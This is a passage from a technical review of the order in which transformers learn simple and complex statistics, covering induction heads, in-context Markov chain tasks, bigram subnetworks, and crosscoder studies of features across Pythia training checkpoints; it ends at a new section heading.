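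They then trained a BERT-style transformer on the real stories to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Its loss was about the same on every clone until around step 6,000. The model improved little on the three-token clone after step 10,000 and on the nine-token clone after step 30,000, but was still improving on the 33-token clone at step 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, stopped improving on low-order clones within 500 steps but kept improving on higher-order ones.

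The flat loss on the low-order clones is consistent with the model keeping its early predictions and adding to them, but the mechanism could also have changed without affecting the loss. The results may differ from those on bigram text because the test material differs. The clones began as real stories, and Rende and colleagues could not rule out leftover correlations. The clones' interactions can also link distant tokens, whereas bigram text preserves almost no patterns longer than two tokens.

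In a more controlled experiment, they trained a three-layer version of their simplified model on artificial sequences with four-token interactions. The last layer's weights moved first, and the loss settled at the lowest value possible using only interactions between pairs of tokens. The middle layer moved next, and the loss fell to the lowest value possible with three-token interactions. The first layer moved near the end. The formula for a three-token interaction multiplies the weights of an earlier layer by those of the last, so the three-token solution depends on the layer that produced the solution for pairs. This is a clear case of building on earlier structure, but the model's design makes it almost unavoidable. They also measured only how far each layer had moved from its starting weights, which does not show whether the last layer's solution for pairs stayed intact.

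### Spectral bias and common patterns

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn functions that vary slowly with the input before functions that vary rapidly. It concerns the shape of the function a network learns, while distributional simplicity bias concerns which statistics of the data the network uses. In the single neuron studied by Refinetti and colleagues, the boundary remained a straight line throughout training, but its direction came to depend on higher-order statistics.

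*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates pairwise correlations from higher-order information in images. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In textures that look much the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations and the phases carry only higher-order information. The researchers trained a network to tell cotton from lace and tested it on images whose phases had been swapped between the two classes. Early in training, it did about as well on the swapped images as on the originals, but later it did worse on the swapped ones. The network had learned to use amplitudes before phases. The distinction between amplitude and phase does not depend on whether the waves are slow or rapid.

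Biderman and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which is that networks might simply learn common patterns first, and common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, might happen to be simple. Frequency and simplicity are hard to separate in text, even in principle, because "as per usual" can never occur more often than "as per". In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens while training language models on ordinary text. Their models learned a token earlier if it was frequent, and also if a short stretch of context was enough to predict it.

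Frequency cannot fully explain why simple statistics are learned first, because the same order appears in artificial data that holds frequency constant. In the proof by Bardone and colleagues, every example contains both the pairwise and the fourth-order pattern, yet the fourth-order pattern takes far more examples to learn. Lampinen and colleagues made their easy and hard properties equally common, and the network still learned the easy one first.

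Frequency does have an effect of its own, however. When Lampinen and colleagues made some properties true in only 10% of examples instead of 50%, the rarer properties accounted for less of the variation in the network's activations than equally difficult common ones. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) shows that frequency also matters among patterns of the same order. In its analysis, plain gradient descent learns bigrams poorly when a few words are very common and most are rare, as in natural language, and the problem grows with the vocabulary.

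Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, account for both effects by treating learning as data compression. The aim is to minimise

bits needed to describe the model + bits needed to describe the data using the model

A rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 2 bits each time it applies shortens the total description only after 500 uses. A more common rule reaches 500 uses sooner, and a simpler rule needs fewer uses. On a partly artificial classification task, as the amount of training data grew, networks changed which features they relied on in the same order as an ideal compressor.

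## How a model moves from one solution to the next

The order in which a model learns statistics does not show what happens to its weights when it moves to a new solution. These changes are hard to see in a model trained on ordinary text, because it learns many patterns at once. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a small task whose solutions they knew in advance.

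### The in-context Markov chain task

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. In this task, every training sequence comes from a new chain with randomly chosen probabilities. Nothing a model stores about one chain helps with the next, so the model has to estimate each chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the sequence so far is

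A B A B B A B A A B A

The unigram estimate ignores the order. Since 5 of the 11 tokens are B, it gives B a probability of 5/11, or 45%. The bigram estimate considers only what followed the earlier As, which was B four times and A once. Its formula is

P(next is j, given that the current token is i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + K)

Here c_ij is how often j has followed i, N_i is how often any token has followed i, and K is the number of possible tokens. The added 1 and K come from treating all possible chains as equally likely at first. The result is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, so B is more likely under the bigram estimate, while A is slightly more likely under the unigram estimate.

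To make these estimates in the Markov chain task, the model's weights only need to hold a procedure for counting. By contrast, a language model stores the link from "per" to "cent" in its weights because the pair is common in its training text.

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers. The models' predictions were uniform at first. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram estimate and stayed near it for a long time. After a second sudden drop, the predictions matched the bigram estimate and had moved away from the unigram one. By then the two layers had formed an induction head that gathers counts from every earlier copy of the current token. In a one-layer transformer, the second drop never happened.

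A transformer with three heads per layer, trained on sequences in which each token depended on the two before it, went from uniform predictions to unigram, bigram and finally trigram estimates. The loss again showed plateaus and sudden drops.

### Whether the unigram solution causes a delay

In some chains, word counts carry no information. If A and B are equally likely to repeat, for example, both occur equally often in the long run. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on data ranging from chains like these to chains where the unigram estimate is the best possible, and tested all the models on the original task. The models trained without any useful unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau.

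A model can therefore learn the bigram solution without a unigram stage, and that stage may slow the learning. The evidence for a delay is weaker, because changing the chains also changes what else a model can learn from them. Chains without a unigram signal might be better training data for bigrams.

The researchers found a possible mechanism in a simplified model. A list of position weights, v, replaces the first layer, with v₁ for the current token and v₂ for the previous one. A matrix W replaces the matching done by the second layer. The two solutions look like this:

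| Solution | Position weights | Matching matrix W |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | All on v₁ | All entries equal |
| Bigram | All on v₂ | Diagonal, so each token matches only itself |

In a calculation for a two-token chain starting from uniform weights, the first training step correctly raises the diagonal entries of W about four times as much as the others, but it also wrongly raises v₁ the most. v₂ becomes the largest position weight only at the second step, because its gradient depends on W already being partly diagonal. If W changes slowly, it stays almost uniform while v puts the most weight on the current token, which is the unigram solution.

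Progress in the first layer thus depends on earlier progress in the second. Training here builds on earlier structure, but that structure is a partly formed matching rule, not the unigram estimate. The simplified model could represent the unigram solution but spent little or no time near it during training. The first layer also gained some useless weight on tokens three, five and other odd numbers of places back. The same pattern appeared in the real transformer shortly before its second drop in loss.

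### Why training slows at simpler solutions

The gradient is a list of slopes that give the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which every slope is zero, so gradient descent has no direction in which to move. It may be the best solution available, but it may also be a saddle point, from which the right combination of changes would still lower the loss. A loss with only two weights can have one:

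L = ½(1 − ab)²

The slope of the loss is −b(1 − ab) for a and −a(1 − ab) for b. When a and b are both zero, both slopes are zero, because changing either one has no effect while the other is zero. The loss at that point is ½, though it could fall to zero if ab were 1. If both start at 0.01, they grow very slowly at first and then faster and faster, so a plot of the loss shows a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

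In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) proved that simpler solutions to the Markov chain task are close to being stationary points for a simplified two-layer transformer. Their theorem covers chains in which each token depends on the previous n−1 tokens, for any n.

In this transformer, the full n-gram solution uses n−1 heads in the first layer. Head 1 copies the previous token, head 2 copies the one before that, and so on. The second layer finds earlier places in the sequence with the same recent history and averages the tokens that followed. A k-gram solution, for k smaller than n, is the same construction with some heads inactive. For instance, to turn a trigram solution into a bigram one, Varre and colleagues set the output of head 2 and the second-layer weights that read it to zero. Switching off head 1 as well leaves the unigram solution.

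The proof uses a general formula for the slope of the loss with respect to a weight θ:

slope = average of Σ (predicted probability − true probability) × (change in log predicted probability per unit of θ)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. At the bigram solution, the predicted probability of a token after A is right on average, but too high for some choices of the token before A and too low for others. A small change to a weight could reduce these errors only if its effect depended on that earlier token. No weight has such an effect, because head 2 is off and the second layer does not use its output. As with a and b, turning on only the head or only the second layer's use of it does not change the prediction.

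The errors cancel exactly only if the sequences are infinitely long and the attention weights infinitely large, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. On this account, a new stage adds to the previous one. Training can move from bigrams to trigrams by activating head 2 and connecting it, while head 1 still works as before.

However, the theorem describes only the loss near these solutions. It does not show that a model must pass through them during training, or how it leaves them. A model can also build the same estimates in other ways, such as by having several heads copy the same token.

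### How heads divide the work

When Varre and colleagues trained their simplified transformer on trigram sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens, it learned one of these other constructions. The two first-layer heads began with uniform attention. At the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token. One of them then shifted to the token before that, and the model began to give trigram estimates. The model kept the earlier function but repurposed one of the two heads that had been duplicating it, rather than activating an idle head.

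Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied this kind of change in more detail in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads on sequences that all came from one fixed process, so the model could store the process's statistics in its weights. Each token depended on the 12 before it, in three groups of four, and some groups had more influence than others.

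All three heads first attended to the most influential group. One head later moved to the next group, and finally each head attended to a different group. As the heads moved, the predictions were closest first to those of a model limited to 4 previous tokens, then to those of a model limited to 8, and then 12.

Yüksel and colleagues derived equations for a simplified version of the task. While three heads share one pattern, each contributes a third of it. When one head moves to new positions, the other two each have to contribute half. The move also causes a temporary error, because that head is learning what the new positions predict while still attending partly to the old ones, so it applies the new rule to the wrong tokens. The remaining heads learn an opposite contribution that cancels the error, and this correction fades as the moving head stops attending to the old positions. The researchers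 found the same opposing weights in a small transformer trained on the original task.

An early function can therefore survive a transition in which every head's weights change, which is another reason not to judge overwriting by how far the weights have moved.

Another reason models pause at simpler solutions is that their heads start out with nearly the same weights. If the heads start out exactly alike, they receive the same updates and stay identical, so the model learns only the first pattern. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer with an MLP layer can learn a general form of induction head. Varre and colleagues point out that this proof uses a three-stage training procedure and starts different heads on different tokens, which removes the stages seen in their own experiments.

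### Simpler estimates inside a finished induction head

A finished solution may still use the simpler estimates. An induction head that counted only exact matches would do badly on longer patterns, because most of them occur rarely or never in a single sequence. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed that a two-layer transformer can also give some weight to partial matches:

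weight of an earlier position = e^(β × number of matching tokens)

The number β sets how much more weight the head gives to better matches. Suppose the model compares the last two tokens with earlier pairs, and β is 2. An earlier position gets a weight of about 55 if both tokens match, 7 if one matches and 1 if neither does, so eight partial matches together outweigh one exact match. The prediction is a mixture of trigram, bigram and unigram estimates, and it relies on the simpler ones when the exact pair has not occurred before. If β is very large, only exact matches affect the prediction.

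D'Angelo and colleagues found this spread of attention in trained models, including a standard two-layer transformer with an MLP layer. It depended on the data. The models attended to partial matches when contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations. When contexts were unrelated and each sequence began with a special marker, the trained model attended only to exact matches and to the marker. Attention to the marker had the same effect as the added 1 in the bigram formula.

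The simpler estimates thus contribute to the output when they improve it. It is less clear whether they are left over from an earlier stage. The researchers examined finished models, so the mixture could have formed late in training.

### Induction heads without help from earlier structure

The new stage in these examples adds to an earlier one but might not depend on it. Researchers can test this by removing everything else from the model and checking whether the new solution still forms. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Each sequence listed items with their labels and then repeated one item, and the model had to give that item's label.

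They proved that, under certain conditions, training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Nineteen numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, therefore describe all the weights at any point in training. Only three became large:

- one makes each label attend to the item before it
- one makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches
- one sends that label to the output.

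Together these three numbers form an induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero and trained only these three, the induction head formed just as quickly or slightly faster, so nothing else the model learned had helped it form. Parts of the induction head may still depend on one another, however, because the three numbers always grew in the same order.

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the whole data distribution, and that the data have no preferred direction. For language, a more important limit is that the items and labels were new random vectors in every sequence, so stored bigrams would have been useless. The experiment rules out help from the rest of this model, but it cannot show whether knowing common word pairs helps a language model form induction heads.

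Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found an early contribution that later became unnecessary. They used the task with two labelled characters and a third to label, but assigned labels at random from a set of five in every sequence, so the network could not switch to stored labels as it did in their 2025 study. Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%, because the network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which of them was correct. Induction heads then formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

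The researchers next removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but left everything the second layer received from it unchanged. This reduced the finished network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. At earlier checkpoints, the same contribution had lowered the loss, perhaps through simple rules that predict the next token from one earlier token.

The first layer's direct route to the output no longer mattered, but the layer remained essential because some of its heads supplied the induction heads with the previous token. This ablation can't show whether the weights behind the early contribution survived, or whether that contribution helped induction heads form. Blocking the direct route from the start of training would better test whether the contribution helped.

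Singh and colleagues tested the eight attention heads in the second layer. In the finished network, ablating any head except the strongest had almost no effect. Networks trained from the start with only one of these heads still solved the task but took longer, so the extra heads had sped up learning even though the finished network hardly needed them.

They also looked for the cause of the plateau using a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they supplied some of the network's activations in their ideal form and let it learn the rest. The circuit had three parts: fetching the previous token, matching it and copying the label. When they supplied two of these parts, the network learned the third smoothly. When it had to learn all three, there was a long plateau, as there is when a loss depends on the product a × b × c. The parts of the new solution slowed one another's learning,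 so a plateau is not in itself evidence that an old solution is delaying the new one.

### A proven transition from a 4-gram to an induction head

In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) gave a model both kinds of solution to learn at once. The tokens were random numbers, and the target had two parts:

output 1 = α/(1 + α) × the token two places before the current one

output 2 = 1/(1 + α) × the prediction of an induction head

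The first output is a very simple 4-gram prediction, which depends only on the last three tokens. The number α sets its weight relative to the second output, induction. The researchers trained the first layer until it recorded the previous token at every position, then held it fixed and trained two heads in the second layer, one for each output. Both heads used the first layer's record.

They proved that, with long sequences and small initial weights, this second period of training has four phases:

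1. The error on the 4-gram part falls by at least 99%, while at least 99% of the error on the induction part remains.
2. The induction part stays on a plateau.
3. The induction part improves suddenly.
4. Both errors approach zero.

The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to

(1 + α)² × L × log(1/σ) / w²

where L is the length of the sequence, σ is the initial size of the weights, and w sets how closely tokens must match in the target. Doubling the length of the sequence roughly doubles the plateau, and so does reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001. Induction is slow to start because its matching strength is the product of two weights that both begin near zero. The 4-gram head depends directly on a single position weight, which can grow at once. The induction part also accounts for less of the total error, so it has a weaker effect on training.

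The 4-gram solution's error continues to fall after induction emerges, and the model ends with both solutions. This follows from the design, which gives each solution its own head and its own output, so the two never compete. In a language model they can compete, for example when one predicts "cent" and the other "mile" for the same position. The proof explains why induction can arrive late and suddenly, but it doesn't show whether induction displaces an n-gram prediction when the two disagree.

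### How far the results apply to large models

Of these results, the explanation for plateaus is the most likely to apply to large language models, since induction heads in any transformer depend on two layers working together. Singh and colleagues note that large language models also form induction heads at about the time of a sudden change in loss. Attention spread over partial matches in a standard transformer as well as in simplified ones.

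What happens to early solutions is harder to infer. Most of these tasks had nothing like the link from "per" to "cent" to store, so the experiments could not show whether such a link survives. Most of the models also had no MLP layers, which give a language model more room to store associations. Even for the Markov chain task, Varre and colleagues say it is unclear what transformers compute on sequences of realistic length, and their theorem does not resolve the question.

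A model's size may also affect how it adopts a new solution. A small model with only two or three heads, all attending to the same tokens, has to reassign one before it can use another part of the context. A large model has many more heads and could leave the old ones unchanged, although heads in language models do sometimes change function during training. Its early predictions might therefore survive more often than these experiments suggest, and researchers can test this in the finished model.

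## Early predictions and features inside finished models

Chang and Bergen looked for surviving bigram predictions in finished GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. In each model, they searched for a bigram subnetwork, a subset of the attention and MLP weights that gives bigram predictions when the rest of those weights are set to zero. They left the embeddings, the unembedding and the rescaling weights in place.

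### How the search works

The search assigns each weight a number m and calculates a mask value from it:

mask value = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

The temperature T shrinks by about 0.1% at every step, which pushes the mask values toward 0 or 1. For example, when T is 1, an m of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51. After 5,000 steps, T is about 150 times smaller, and the same m gives a value above 0.999.

The search rewards a subnetwork for matching bigram predictions and penalizes it for keeping weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at zero, the search kept about half of the weights, because most made little difference whether they were kept or not. A small subnetwork found with a large λ is therefore better evidence of which weights matter.

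Chang and Bergen scored each subnetwork by correlating its loss at each position with the loss of true bigram predictions. The correlation was 0.632 for the full Pythia 1B model and 0.987 for its best subnetwork. A subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings, reached 0.959.

Subnetworks with more than about 10 million weights hardly improved the match, whatever the size of the model. That is about 12% of the non-embedding weights in Pythia 160M, but only about 1% in Pythia 1B. Keeping bigram predictions therefore takes a much smaller share of a large model's weights, which fits what Belrose and colleagues suggest, that larger models have room for both old and new solutions.

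The largest share of each subnetwork was in the first MLP layer. To see what that layer does, Chang and Bergen measured how far each layer's activations had to rotate to line up with the model's final activations, which encode its next-token prediction. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M reduced it from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees, far more than a random subnetwork of the same size. The first layer seems to turn information about the current token into a rough prediction of the next one, and the bigram subnetwork can do this alone.

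### Whether the search creates what it finds

The search can succeed even in random networks. With λ at zero, the correlations with bigram predictions were:

| What the search started from | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Random model | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Random layers with trained embeddings and unembedding | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Trained embeddings and unembedding only, with the layers removed | 0.305 | 0.628 |

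With trained embeddings and a trained unembedding, the search did as well in random layers as in trained ones. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings and unembedding, although they need some layers between them to produce good predictions. These scores do not show that training prepared the layers to predict bigrams. However, with λ at zero the search could keep about half the weights, which makes success easier. A stricter control would limit it to 0.17% of the weights in random layers, with the same trained embeddings and unembedding.

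Ablation gives better evidence that the trained layers matter. Chang and Bergen compared each bigram subnetwork with an "optimal" subnetwork, which they trained to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. Removing the bigram subnetwork raised the loss about as much as removing the optimal one, even though the optimal one was larger. In Pythia 1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights were also in the optimal subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. When the optimal subnetworks had to be very small, their predictions resembled bigram predictions more than those of the full model.

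The weights are clearly important, but the damage was too general to show that the full model uses them for bigrams. A model that had lost only its bigram knowledge should still predict well where longer context determines the next token, instead of repeating one token everywhere. The weights probably also compute information that later layers need for other predictions. Chang and Bergen do not claim that finished models make hidden bigram predictions partway through their layers. The evidence that the model still uses these weights is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses them for their original purpose.

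### Persistence and decompression

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The subnetworks matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's output was closest to those predictions. The model's bigram information was still improving while its output moved away from bigrams. This is evidence that forgetting did not cause the early rise in loss on bigram text, which ended around step 1,000.

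After step 4,000, the search needed more weights to get an equally good match. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of about 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen call this decompression and suggest that later training partly repurposed the weights for more complex predictions.

The data on location fit this explanation. Later subnetworks were more spread out, and by the end about 18% of the weights in Pythia 1B's subnetwork were in attention layers, even though a bigram prediction does not need attention to look back at earlier tokens. If other functions had taken over part of the first MLP layer, the search would have had to find substitutes elsewhere.

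But decompression could also happen without repurposing. The embeddings change during training, and a subnetwork that worked well with the old ones may need extra weights to work with the new ones. Its weights may also have come to depend more on the rest of the model, which the mask removes. Because Chang and Bergen searched for a new subnetwork at each checkpoint, their results do not show whether the same weights produced bigram predictions at step 4,000 and at the end. Applying the mask from step 4,000 to the final weights would test this more directly. If the old mask still gave bigram predictions, its weights would have kept at least part of their original function.

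### Simple patterns in single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found more direct signs of repurposing. They studied the small two-layer transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had identified stages LM1 to LM5. They estimated a local learning coefficient for each attention head, varying only that head's weights, rather than one for the whole model. A higher value suggests that the head holds more information. In the second layer, heads with higher values had generally memorised more multigrams (common sequences of about three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps between them). Heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had lower values.

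Researchers can also calculate the loss on one kind of text to measure how much information the head holds about it. Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams, so the text has few of the patterns that require two layers. Early in training, each head's coefficient was about the same on this text as on ordinary text. From around stage LM3, the coefficient on the generated text fell relative to that on ordinary text in every head, which suggests that information about simple multigrams was becoming less important in the heads.

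Some of the largest falls were in heads that had taken on other functions, such as induction, by the end of training. More surprisingly, others were in first-layer heads that helped to predict multigrams throughout training. When Wang and colleagues ablated one of these first-layer heads at step 8,500, the model got worse at predicting one set of multigrams. Ablating it at the end of training mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets, which also depended on a particular head in the second layer.

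To test whether the two layers worked together, the researchers replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to the second-layer bracket head. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets, as in "(a (b) c)", but it had little effect on brackets without nesting by the end. The second-layer head had apparently come to rely on the first layer for nested brackets, the harder task. The connections between these heads, measured from their weights, also strengthened during LM4.

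Wang and colleagues also found simple multigrams whose prediction depended on a first-layer head at step 8,500 and on a second-layer head at step 50,000. The model could therefore keep predicting a pattern after the head that originally handled it had changed function.

The coefficients are less reliable than the ablations because nobody knows their true values for a transformer, and Wang and colleagues trust the estimates mainly for ranking heads. The model also had no MLP layers. Repurposing may be less common in a standard transformer, which has more capacity.

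### Following features with crosscoders

Other researchers track the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and ideally it responds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. But autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints learn different sets of features (called dictionaries), which makes it hard to tell whether a feature in the earlier checkpoint is still present in the later one.

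A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It takes the activations that each checkpoint produces for the same text and computes a single list of feature strengths, f. From that list it reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint c:

reconstructed activations at c = W_c f + b_c

Each column of the matrix W_c gives the direction of one feature at checkpoint c, and the column's length shows how strongly the feature is present there. The crosscoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is not needed for reconstruction.

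In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed at random initialisation, dropped and recovered at around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form at around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints were from step 1,000 or later, so a typical feature that formed then was present in nearly all of them.

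Complex features tended to peak later than simple ones, but the correlation was only 0.31. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

A feature can also last while its direction changes. In the 160-million-parameter model, the average direction of a feature before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to its direction afterwards. From then on, features rotated more slowly and kept some of their original direction until the end of training. The early change may not show overwriting, because the averages included features that barely existed before step 1,000, and their earlier directions may have been little more than noise.

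Ge and colleagues also examined sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words back. Features for plural nouns were the first to contribute to the model's choice of verb. Features that responded to the end of the phrase between noun and verb contributed later, and the feature that contributed most changed several times during training. The model's behaviour therefore came to depend on different features, even though many of the earlier ones were still present.

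### From particular tokens to grammatical categories

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured which features affected grammar at different points in training. They compared Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. For each feature, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature's strength were zero. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total for all three:

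share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| at all three checkpoints

The shares for four features show how differently features can develop:

| What the feature responds to | Step 500 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The token "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
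| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features mostly responded to particular tokens, and later ones more often to grammatical categories. The most important features at step 2,000 were often still important at the end of training. But many others mattered mainly at one of these two checkpoints, even though accuracy barely changed between them.

Bayazit and colleagues found a similar development in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Early in training, it had separate features for similar grammar in different languages, and later it had more features that worked across several languages. The old features may have broadened, or new ones may have replaced them.

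The shares have their own limits. A feature's share can fall because its effect shrank or because its effect at another checkpoint was larger. The calculation also ignores whether the effect helped or hurt the correct answer. People had to judge what each feature responded to, and features from early checkpoints were especially hard to interpret.

### A small group of long-lasting features

Whether early features remain present is a separate question from whether they remain important. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers at seven Pythia checkpoints. They matched features between checkpoints by how similarly the features responded to 20,000 tokens. In each of two models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, about 50 broad features lasted through most of the later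 checkpoints. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present by step 1,000.

The researchers then removed whole groups of features from all four layers at once and measured the increase in loss:

| Features removed | 160M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Equally broad but shorter-lived | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | +0.24 |

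The long-lasting features mattered most in both models, although the uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlapped in the smaller one. Removing features one at a time revealed no difference, perhaps because the remaining features could compensate.

Most of the increase in the smaller model's loss came from removing features that respond to fragments of characters and similar low-level material. Removing the 19 least interpretable long-lasting features raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide uncertainty range, whereas removing the other 32 raised it by only 0.001. The results give little support to the idea that the rest of the model depends on early, recognisable concepts. About a third of the long-lasting features were weakly active before training, so later stages may have inherited part of this structure from the random starting weights and how the text divides into tokens.

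What each feature responded to stabilized early in training, but its direction kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final model's feature directions with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, at least as much as when they removed the features. Later layers had learned by the end of training to use the features in their new directions, so the increase doesn't show that the early directions were poor.

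### Changes in the unembedding

The unembedding also changes during training, and this can make an internal structure seem to appear later than it really does. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, start from the formula for a token's score, h · w, where h is the model's final activation vector and w is the token's row in the unembedding. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

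Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The model's output can therefore change because its activations changed, its unembedding changed, or both did. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B's activations at step 1,000 produce the wrong answer, "is", with that step's unembedding, but the right answer, "are", with the final unembedding.

He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding at 32 checkpoints to follow how it changed. In three Pythia models, the rows changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. By step 1,000 in Pythia 160M, probes could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as animal nouns, from the rows.

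By step 512 in Pythia 6.9B, a probe could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb form was still at chance. In Pythia 1B, pairing the activations from step 256 with the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the loss on ordinary text by 1.50, so the activations already contained information that the step-256 unembedding could not use. Dating an early structure by the model's outputs may therefore place its start too late.

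He and colleagues also tested the cause by training four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. When it learned faster, its features peaked earlier and the gap between what probes could detect and what the model predicted closed sooner. The final losses were almost the same.

Their results also show that a method can easily exaggerate the loss of early structure. In the main crosscoder for Pythia 1B, 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When He and colleagues left out all checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. They suggest that the fading features might reflect the unigram stage, but features from that stage should probably still have been visible at step 256 and faded afterwards. Most of the fading features seem more likely to be left over from the random starting weights.

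The unembedding changes a great deal overall. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares the input embeddings and unembedding of OLMo-7B, another open model, with their starting values. By step 50,000, the cosine similarity (where 1 means no change in direction) was about 0.75 for the input embeddings but only 0.38 for the unembedding.

Even so, finished models still use unigram information there. *The Direction of Ignorance* divides the model's prediction into a part along the unigram direction and a part that depends on context:

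probability of a token ∝ (its unigram probability)^k × (support from context)

Word frequency has its full effect when k is 1 and none when k is 0. In Llama models, k was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high when the tokens were in random order and jumped when the text switched abruptly from one article to another. The models therefore relied more on word frequency when the context was less informative.

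The researchers also changed k directly while a small Llama model solved school mathematics problems. Reducing k by 35% at every token removed about 14% of the errors, while increasing it worsened performance. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant. Finished models therefore still perform the function of the unigram stage, sometimes to their disadvantage, whether or not the original mechanism has survived.

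### Where the methods agree and what they miss

Several of these studies place a major change at around step 1,000 of Pythia's training. They all used models trained with similar schedules on the same kind of text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Stecher and colleagues also had no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, so they could not tell when in that period the change happened. In OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found a similar early change but could not clearly distinguish it from chance. The learning rate, which stops rising at step 1,430 in Pythia, may be a common cause, but halving this warm-up period in one small model did not change when the unembedding's features typically peaked.

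Their conclusions about early predictions differ because each method detects different things:

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Search for a bigram subnetwork | Whether the same weights did the job earlier, and whether the full model still uses them for it |
| Refined learning coefficient | Which patterns a head has learned, unless ablation identifies them |
| Crosscoder on activations | Statistics spread across many directions, and changes in layers it does not cover |
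| Crosscoder on the unembedding | Changes in the layers before it |

The bigram stage is the clearest example of how an early solution could seem to have disappeared in crosscoder results. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia learned unigram and bigram statistics before most of its lasting features formed. A crosscoder might therefore find few features from that stage, even though a mask search can still recover bigram predictions from the finished model. The crosscoder results do not establish that anything was erased, since none of these studies measured how quickly a model relearns a faded feature.

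## Attention heads that gain, lose or change functions

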